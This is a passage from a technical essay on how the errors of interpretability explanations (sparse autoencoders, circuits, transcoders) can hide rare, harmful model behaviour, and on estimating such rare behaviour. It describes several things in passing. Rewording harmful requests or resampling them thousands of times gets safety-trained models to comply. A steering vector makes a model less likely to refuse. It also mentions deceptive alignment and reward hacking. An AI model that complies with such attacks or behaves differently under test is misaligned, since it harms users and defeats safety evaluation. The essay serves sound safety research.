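In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that an autoencoder's errors are highly systematic, which makes them matter more than random noise spread evenly over all texts. They studied autoencoders for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 language models on about 247,000 tokens. A linear function of the model's activations predicted between 70% and 95% of the variation in the squared size of the error from token to token, so people who use such an explanation could learn to predict where it is unreliable. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

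Some of these weak spots involve uncommon text. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that reconstruction error on single tokens is higher for less common ones, because the training data contain far more examples of common tokens. Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing in their autoencoders increased the loss least on mathematics exercises and most on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect this is because the training text was mainly English. The same autoencoder can therefore meet a tolerance for one user and miss it for another who writes in different languages.

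An average over ordinary text can also miss a change in a specific skill. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trained autoencoders for GPT-2 small with an extra objective meant to keep information in the activations easy to read out. In a test on ordinary text, these autoencoders preserved the model's predictions about as well as standard autoencoders did on average, but they did worse on indirect object identification.

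These studies look for patterns in the errors of real models, where nobody knows the correct list of features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from a known list of 3,200 features, whose chances of being active ranged from about 3 in a million to about 6%. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, so their squared reconstruction error was about 29% of the error from always predicting the average activation. Yet three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent.

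Averaging explains much of this. Korznikov and colleagues drew the features' frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, while the rarer half, 1,600 features, account for about 0.7%. Since a feature adds to the variance roughly in proportion to how often it is active, an autoencoder that ignores all 1,600 loses less than one percentage point of explained variance. Average loss hides rare errors in the same way. A missing feature that adds 18 to the loss on one token in 100,000 raises the average by only 0.00018.

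Frequency is only part of the explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally frequent, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, but another recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. So you can't tell from explained variance whether an autoencoder has found the right features, even when none of them is rare.

In real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. The restricted versions explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the full ones, and did about as well on tests of interpretability and of editing the model's behaviour. This resembles the vacuity results, since very different explanations pass the same tests. The comparison is limited, though, because one restricted version required each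 direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so up to 36% of its squared length could still be learned.

### When one direction dominates the score

Explained variance is an average over directions as well as over tokens. In many language models, a few activations on certain tokens are enormous. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that because of these massive activations, a single direction can account for as much as 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer. Let w be that direction's share. The unexplained share of the total variance, U, is then a weighted average:

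$$U_{\text{total}}=w\,U_{\text{main direction}}+(1-w)\,U_{\text{everything else}}$$

Autoencoders reconstruct the main direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and the second is multiplied by 1 − w, which is tiny. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained. The usual score understated the error in those directions by a factor of about 890.

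Whether this happens can depend on a single token in each text. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the massive activations are on the first token, and excluding it reduces the main direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7% even without that token. A tolerance stated as explained variance can therefore mean different things in different models, even when researchers treat the first token in the same way.

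Delisle and Tan also trained autoencoders with the main direction removed and added it back afterwards. This reduced the unexplained variance in the other directions by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% for the other models they tested. Much of the error was therefore not a side effect of the massive activations.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, grouped tokens into quarters by activation size and found a more extreme gap. Their standard autoencoder for Qwen3-8B had a headline explained variance of 0.77. On the quarter with the largest activations, its reconstructions were 9.5 times as large as the originals, and the explained variance was −184. A negative value means that always predicting the average would have done better. The headline figure must weight tokens very differently from a simple average of the four quarters, because the other three scores, each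 at most 1, couldn't offset −184.

Yet this autoencoder scored about 0.99 for loss recovered. A large error in the activations doesn't always produce a large error in the output, because most modern transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it. If a reconstruction points in the right direction but is much too large, the error may barely affect the next layer. Naihin and Stambler confirmed that size matters little by swapping the directions and sizes of activations between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping sizes.

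### Whether the tails are heavy

No study seems to have established that the errors of circuits or autoencoders are heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Naihin and Stambler use the term for the sizes of activations in the residual stream, not for errors. Korznikov and colleagues use it for the frequencies of their artificial features, some of which are far rarer than others.

The percentiles for the three circuits point the other way. One simple check is to compare the rise from the 99th to the 99.99th percentile with the rise from the 95th to the 99th. Shifting or rescaling the errors doesn't change this ratio, and it is higher when the tail is heavier:

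| Distribution of errors | Ratio of the two rises |
|---|---|
| Later-year circuit | 1.5 |
| Documentation circuit | 1.9 |
| Normal (bell curve) | 2.0 |
| Indirect object circuit | 2.4 |
| Exponential | 2.9 |
| Pareto with exponent 1.5 | 31 |

The values for all three circuits are below the exponential distribution's and very far from the Pareto example's. This agrees with uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who describe two of the tails as only slightly thicker than a normal distribution's. But the evidence covers three narrow tasks with template sentences, and ordinary text is far more varied and could produce a different distribution. Also, only 100 of the million tests lie above the 99.99th percentile, and many tests share an input, so the tail beyond that point is largely unknown.

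A fixed transformer has finitely many possible inputs, so its errors have a maximum and, strictly speaking, can't have a heavy tail. "Heavy-tailed" can only describe how the errors are distributed below that maximum. To test whether errors are heavy-tailed in this sense, researchers would have to measure them on a very large sample of realistic text, fit several candidate distributions and check which one best predicts the largest errors in a new sample.

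An average can hide serious errors even when the tail isn't heavy. In the earlier example, the error is 18 on 1% of tokens, and no error exceeds that. The romantic sentences are a milder case, in which unusually large errors fall on a recognisable kind of input. For failures like these, separate error rates for different kinds of input are more informative than the tail exponent.

### Low error from a different mechanism

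An explanation can also have a low error on every common input while computing its answers differently from the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. Since a transcoder replaces the layer's computation, it amounts to a claim about how the layer works.

The toy model's layer computes the absolute value of each input number separately. It can do so with two simple units per number, one that responds to positive values and one to negative values. When the inputs are random and many are zero, the transcoder learns almost exactly these units.

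Olah then repeated one input, p, in the training data. The first three numbers in p are 1 and the rest are 0. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that detects p and outputs p. This gives the right answer, because the absolute value of p is p. Training also favours using few features, and the transcoder now uses one feature for p instead of three. But the layer treats p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised p while the layer has not.

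Small changes to p reveal the difference. Suppose the extra feature adds up the first three numbers, subtracts 2, and outputs the result in all three places. For p, it computes 3 − 2 = 1 and outputs (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first number falls to 0.9, the layer outputs (0.9, 1, 1). The feature computes 2.9 − 2 = 0.9 and, if no other feature is active, the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The explanation falsely implies that the second and third outputs depend on the first input. This barely affects the average error, because p itself is common in the data and inputs very close to it are rare.

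Testing how outputs respond to small input changes can therefore expose a wrong mechanism that the average misses. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's responses to these changes and the layer's, which removed the memorised feature in this example. A perfect match may be the wrong goal in a real model, because its neurons often help represent several features at once, which blurs these responses. A transcoder could also avoid the penalty by using features that respond strongly to changes but are barely active.

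Olah describes the note as very preliminary, and the example includes the repeated input specifically to cause the problem. A transcoder that replaces one layer at a time is also limited in how far it can diverge from the original model, since it must match the true activations after every layer. The example proves that low average error doesn't guarantee the right mechanism, but it doesn't show how often transcoders for real language models learn the wrong one.

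## When rare, large errors matter for safety

An explanation with a small average error can still be wrong about the few inputs on which a model causes serious harm. How much this matters depends on how much the errors overlap with those harmful cases, how many inputs the model receives, and who chooses them.

### Where errors meet harm

Suppose two explanations of a hospital's dosing model are each wrong for one patient in a thousand. The first omits a rounding step that slightly changes the dose for some adults. According to the second, the model lowers the dose for everyone with kidney disease, but it doesn't for patients on dialysis. The error rates are equal, but only the second explanation could lead a doctor to approve an overdose without checking it.

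Let h(x) be the harm that results if people rely on the explanation for input x and it is wrong. When outputs are labels, the expected harm per input is

$$\sum_{x:\,f(x)\neq g(x)} D(x)\,h(x)\;=\;E_D(f,g)\cdot\mathbb{E}\,[\,h(x)\mid f(x)\neq g(x)\,]$$

A bound on the average error limits only the first factor. Yes/no errors all have size 1, but a few can do far more harm than the rest. Of 1,200 errors, 1,199 might waste a minute each, while the other helps somebody make a poison. Size can also be a poor guide to harm when outputs are real numbers. In the earlier loan example, an error of two percentage points reversed a decision, whereas a huge error in predicting a comma would probably hurt nobody.

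To see how much the overlap matters, suppose 0.1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful and an explanation of the chatbot is wrong on 0.1% of queries. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each sends one query a week, the number of harmful answers that the explanation gets wrong could be anywhere in this range:

| How errors and harmful answers relate | Share of queries with both | Number per week |
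|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0 | 0 |
| They are independent | 0.0001% | 1,200 |
| The errors are exactly the harmful answers | 0.1% | 1.2 million |

Assuming independence is risky here. Safety training makes harmful answers the exception, and leaving out exceptions is an easy way to shorten an explanation. For example, the explanation "the model refuses dangerous requests" is wrong exactly when the model complies with one. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a similar argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They expect compression to lose the edge cases, where risks often arise, and cite Bob Rehder's observation that people looking for an explanation may overlook exceptions.

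But many exceptions are harmless. The indirect object circuit did badly on sentences about kisses and necklaces, which is unlikely to hurt anyone. Measuring how many exceptions are also severe requires scoring severity separately from frequency. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) does this for model behaviour by estimating the probability that a severity score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold step by step shows how quickly cases become rarer as severity increases.

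### Ordinary use

In ordinary use, inputs come from roughly the distribution D used to measure the error, so the expected number of errors is the error rate times the number of inputs. One error per million inputs is 1,200 errors a week if each of the 1.2 billion users sends one query a week. The real number would be higher, since people send language models billions of queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

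The same error rate can be negligible in other settings. A hospital that uses a model for 10,000 patients a year would expect one error per century.

If each error does limited damage, the total is what counts, and the average error is the right measure. If a single error would be catastrophic, the chance of at least one matters more. For n independent inputs with error rate p, that chance is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

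If the error rate is one in a million, the chance of at least one error in a million queries is about 63%, although the expected number of errors is exactly one. (Angell and colleagues use these numbers in a footnote but approximate the chance as 1.) To keep the chance of any error in a week below 1% with 1.2 billion queries per week, the error rate would have to be below about one in 120 billion.

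### Changed use

When people start using a model differently, the error can grow by at most a factor of r, the density ratio, which is the largest factor by which any input becomes more likely. This bound is useful only if r is modest, and rewording a question can make r enormous because the new wording may have been very rare before.

Angell and colleagues had a model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick anyone, and estimated the chance that each version would get a harmful answer. Some rewrites changed that chance by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite. The explanation "the model refuses this request" is therefore almost always correct for the original wording but wrong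 more than a quarter of the time for that rewrite.

A model might also behave well only when it detects signs of training or testing. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) discusses this possibility, known as deceptive alignment. Inputs with clear signs of deployment might then have zero probability in tests, so r would be infinite.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in deployment. This makes r finite but possibly huge. If some deployment inputs are 10<sup>12</sup> times as likely in use as under the wide distribution, keeping the failure rate in use below one in a million requires a rate below 10<sup>−18</sup> under the wide distribution, which ordinary testing could not confirm. They add that the definition of failure would have to be very demanding, because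 the wide distribution contains many strange inputs that could trigger a milder failure by accident.

### Someone who chooses the inputs

An attacker chooses inputs rather than drawing them from D, so the relevant measure is the worst-case error on R, the set of inputs that an attacker can find and submit. For a yes/no model, a single mistake on an input in R makes the worst-case error 1, however rare that input is in ordinary use.

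R can be much smaller than the set of all inputs. A web form with drop-down menus accepts only certain combinations, and some inputs are infeasible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which nobody knows how to reverse. Some input may well produce a given hash, but no attacker could expect to find it by searching. However, someone who built an exception into the model would already know which input triggers it.

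An attacker may not need a special input at all, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and an attacker can simply ask again. Angell and colleagues tried 313 harmful requests on five models with safety training, first taking each model's single most predictable answer and then sampling 10,000 random ones:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one predictable answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
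|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The claim "Llama-3.1-8B refuses harmful requests" is right 98.4% of the time when each request is made once. But someone willing to make each request 10,000 times could expect the model to comply at least once with about three quarters of them. However, Llama-3.1-8B is a fairly small model, and a provider can block users who keep repeating a harmful request.

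### What clean tests can rule out

Suppose a model or an explanation fails on a share p of inputs. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, or about e<sup>−np</sup> when p is small. This falls below 5% when np is above about 3. A clean run of n tests therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n:

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that could still occur per week, at 1.2 billion queries |
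|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.6 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 36,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 360 |
| 3.6 billion | 0.00000008% | 1 |

The same limit applies to an explanation checked only by sampling. Suppose the explanation never does X and agreed with the model on all n test inputs. The model can do X only where the two disagree, so it does X on at most about 3/n of inputs. But checking the model's outputs for X on the same n inputs would give the same limit without an explanation. If the explanation had disagreed with the model on 1% of the tests, but the model had never done X, the explanation would give a limit of about 1%, far worse than the 3/n from checking outputs directly. An approximate explanation can therefore strengthen a claim about rare behaviour only if there is evidence for it besides agreement on samples.

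The 3/n rule also assumes that the test inputs come from the distribution the model will face in use, and that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, address both problems at OpenAI by replaying real conversations. They take a conversation with an existing model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. In these replays, the new model suspected a test about as rarely as models do in real use.

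Using about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments, they tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a rate changed by at least 50%, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model's rates. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulated setting and the real one.

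They also predicted that no new misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate of 0.003% or more, which they treat as their detection limit. The table gives the same limit for 100,000 clean tests, so a behaviour just below it could still occur about 36,000 times a week.

### Estimating rare behaviour without waiting for it

Importance sampling is a way to estimate probabilities much smaller than 3/n. Instead of sampling from D, we sample from another distribution q under which the rare behaviour is common, then weight each result to correct for this:

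$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{behaviour}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{behaviour on }x]\right]$$

The earlier function outputs 1 only on a single 20-bit string s, which comes up about once in a million draws under the uniform distribution. If q instead makes each bit match s with probability 90%, s comes up in about 12% of draws, and weighting the draws corrects the estimate to about one in a million. A hundred runs are then enough for a rough estimate, but we could construct q only because we knew s. Without any hint about s, the search will probably find nothing and the estimate will be zero.

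Wu and Hilton tested this idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They tried to estimate the probability that a model's top prediction would be a certain token, for tokens whose true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true values, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs. Two of these methods used importance sampling, using the model's gradients to search for inputs that make the token more likely.

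A third method, which doesn't search for such inputs, splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other input. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of the artificial activations that would produce the token. The estimate relies on the two parts being independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

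Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but artificial activations still gave better estimates than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that use artificial activations because they might work where no search can succeed. In the hash example, treating the code as random immediately gives the probability of any output.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested these methods on the same models and distributions. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling estimates were often exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected for this with an adjustment fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

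Parulekar and Liu propose a method that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, a one-in-a-billion event might be the last of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before. At each stage, their method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token. It was usually the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the method with artificial activations did best because it tends to overestimate. For a safety claim, an overestimate is usually the better mistake, since an estimate of zero can be mistaken for a guarantee that the event won't happen.

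All these experiments involve tiny models and single tokens. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied larger models and more realistic failures. For each test query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They then used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability among many more queries.

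They found that the logarithm of the worst elicitation probability follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the worst value is about 10<sup>−6</sup> among 100 queries and 10<sup>−4</sup> among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the power law predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. This gives 10<sup>−2.67</sup> (0.2%) for 10,000 queries and 10<sup>−1.78</sup> (1.7%) for 100,000. A developer would therefore have reason to worry even if no answer in a test of 1,000 queries had been harmful.

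Jones and colleagues made such forecasts for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. In most of these tests, the "behaviour" was producing one particular sentence, because calculating its probability takes little compute. They also assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as test queries, so the forecasts don't cover changes in how people use the model or attackers who adapt.

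Angell and colleagues measure the chance of any harmful answer using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the model directly. They add a vector to the model's residual stream that makes it less likely to refuse, sample answers from this unsafe version, and weight them by how likely the original model was to give the same answer. They could then forecast the worst case among new queries from the same set of rewrites. The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harmful answers.

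Eshra and colleagues need access only to a model's answers. Like Parulekar and Liu, they work in stages, each requiring a more severe answer than the last. They used as few as 200 runs of a model to estimate how often it gives extremely long answers or repeats itself endlessly. A direct test of 200 runs that found no such answers could only show that the rate was below 1.5%. But their prompts come from a formula that picks tokens using another language model's internal geometry, so they present their probabilities as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates for real use.

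We may eventually be able to estimate such probabilities without running the model on samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that calculating the expected output from the weights is more efficient than sampling, but only for wide networks with random weights, not for trained transformers.

These methods could also measure an explanation's errors. If the explanation is a program, its output on each input either matches the model's or doesn't, so importance sampling could search for inputs where the two differ. Finding none would prove little, because cryptographic results show that rare behaviour can be infeasible to detect by testing.

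### Whether the tail needs a guarantee

Some interpretability researchers want explanations to support guarantees like those engineers prove about software. They argue that engineers can prove that one of a web browser's routines never accesses memory it shouldn't, even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash. The equivalent for a language model would be a proof that some component can't trigger a forbidden output on any input in a limited, precisely defined domain. The researchers accept that a guarantee over every possible prompt isn't possible. Ladner and Althoff's bound on disagreement over a sentence and its synonyms is an example of a guarantee over a limited domain.

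How practical it is to prove a claim about every input depends on the domain. A template with six blanks and ten options for each has a million possible prompts, so testing all of them is a proof. With 20 blanks there are 10<sup>20</sup>, and only a mathematical argument about the network can cover them all. Someone also has to keep inputs inside the domain, which is possible with a form but not with an open chat box.

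Wu and Hilton share part of this concern. They argue that we can't rely on training alone to make a behaviour rare enough if it is so catastrophic that it must never happen. Their own goal, which they describe as more modest, is to estimate the probability of such a behaviour rather than prevent it.

The opposing view is that an approximate explanation is good enough when its errors are harmless, detected as they happen, or covered by other safeguards. Hendrycks and Hiscott come closest to this view. They doubt that a short account of a model's mechanisms can capture the edge cases, but they conclude that safety doesn't require such an account. They would instead set safety objectives and directly test and adjust how the model represents concepts across many neurons.

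Errors are easy to flag when the explanation is a program that predicts the model's output, because we can run both on every input and hold back the answer whenever they differ. This catches every disagreement, including kinds that nobody anticipated, but it can leave many answers to review. An error rate of 0.1% on 1.2 billion queries a week means reviewing 1.2 million answers a week. This check also misses harmful outputs that the explanation correctly predicts, and it can't detect a wrong account of the mechanism while the outputs still match. If the explanation isn't a program, people need some other warning sign. For example, the errors of sparse autoencoders were partly predictable from the model's activations.

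Other safeguards help to the extent that they fail on different inputs:

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}]=\Pr[\text{explanation fails}]\cdot\Pr[\text{safeguard fails}\mid\text{explanation fails}]$$

At 1.2 billion queries a week, an explanation that misses one harmful answer per million queries misses 1,200 a week. A separate filter that misses 1% of those would let 12 through, but if it fails on the same inputs as the explanation, it could let through all 1,200. An attacker will look for inputs on which both fail, so the failure rate under attack may be far higher than the rate measured in ordinary use.

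The two sides disagree less once the setting is clear. If inputs resemble those in the tests and each error does limited damage, most of the effort of proving a guarantee over every input goes to cases that almost never arise. If one failure would be intolerable, or someone else chooses the inputs, a small average error is not enough. A safety case then needs either a worst-case bound on the error over inputs that can occur or a safeguard that doesn't depend on the explanation.

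### Which claims each result threatens

The claim "this model never gives instructions for nerve gas" needs different evidence from "it usually refuses requests about weapons" or "it usually refuses because it detects harmful intent". The impossibility results affect these three kinds of claim differently:

| Result | "Never does X" | "Usually does Y" | "Usually does Y because of Z" |
|---|---|---|---|
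| No short explanation matches a complex model on every input (Rao; Suzuki and Wang) | Can't rest on a short, complete explanation, but may have a separate proof | Unaffected | Unaffected, unless Z is supposed to explain every case |
| Most random functions have no short explanation, even with some errors | May still have a separate proof | Threatened if Y is a short rule for patternless facts | Threatened in the same cases |
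| Some feature attributions can be no better than guessing (Bilodeau and colleagues) | Unaffected | Unaffected | Threatened if the attribution is the only evidence |
| With unrestricted alignment maps, almost any algorithm fits (Sutter and colleagues) | Unaffected | Unaffected | Threatened unless something limits the maps |
| Finding or checking explanations can be intractable | Hard to confirm for an arbitrary network | Easy to check by sampling | Hard to find the smallest set of causes |

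None of these results shows that a "never" claim is false. The earlier dosing model, for example, can never recommend a dose above the cap in its last line. The more common problem is that the evidence for a "never" claim is a set of tests with no failures, which supports only "rarely".

"Because" claims can be wrong even when the explanation predicts every output correctly, yet they are the claims that would help most with untested inputs. If a model refuses dangerous requests because it recognises the intent behind them, it should also refuse most rewordings. If it refuses because it recognises certain words, it could do just as well on a test set full of those words but comply with dangerous requests that use different ones.
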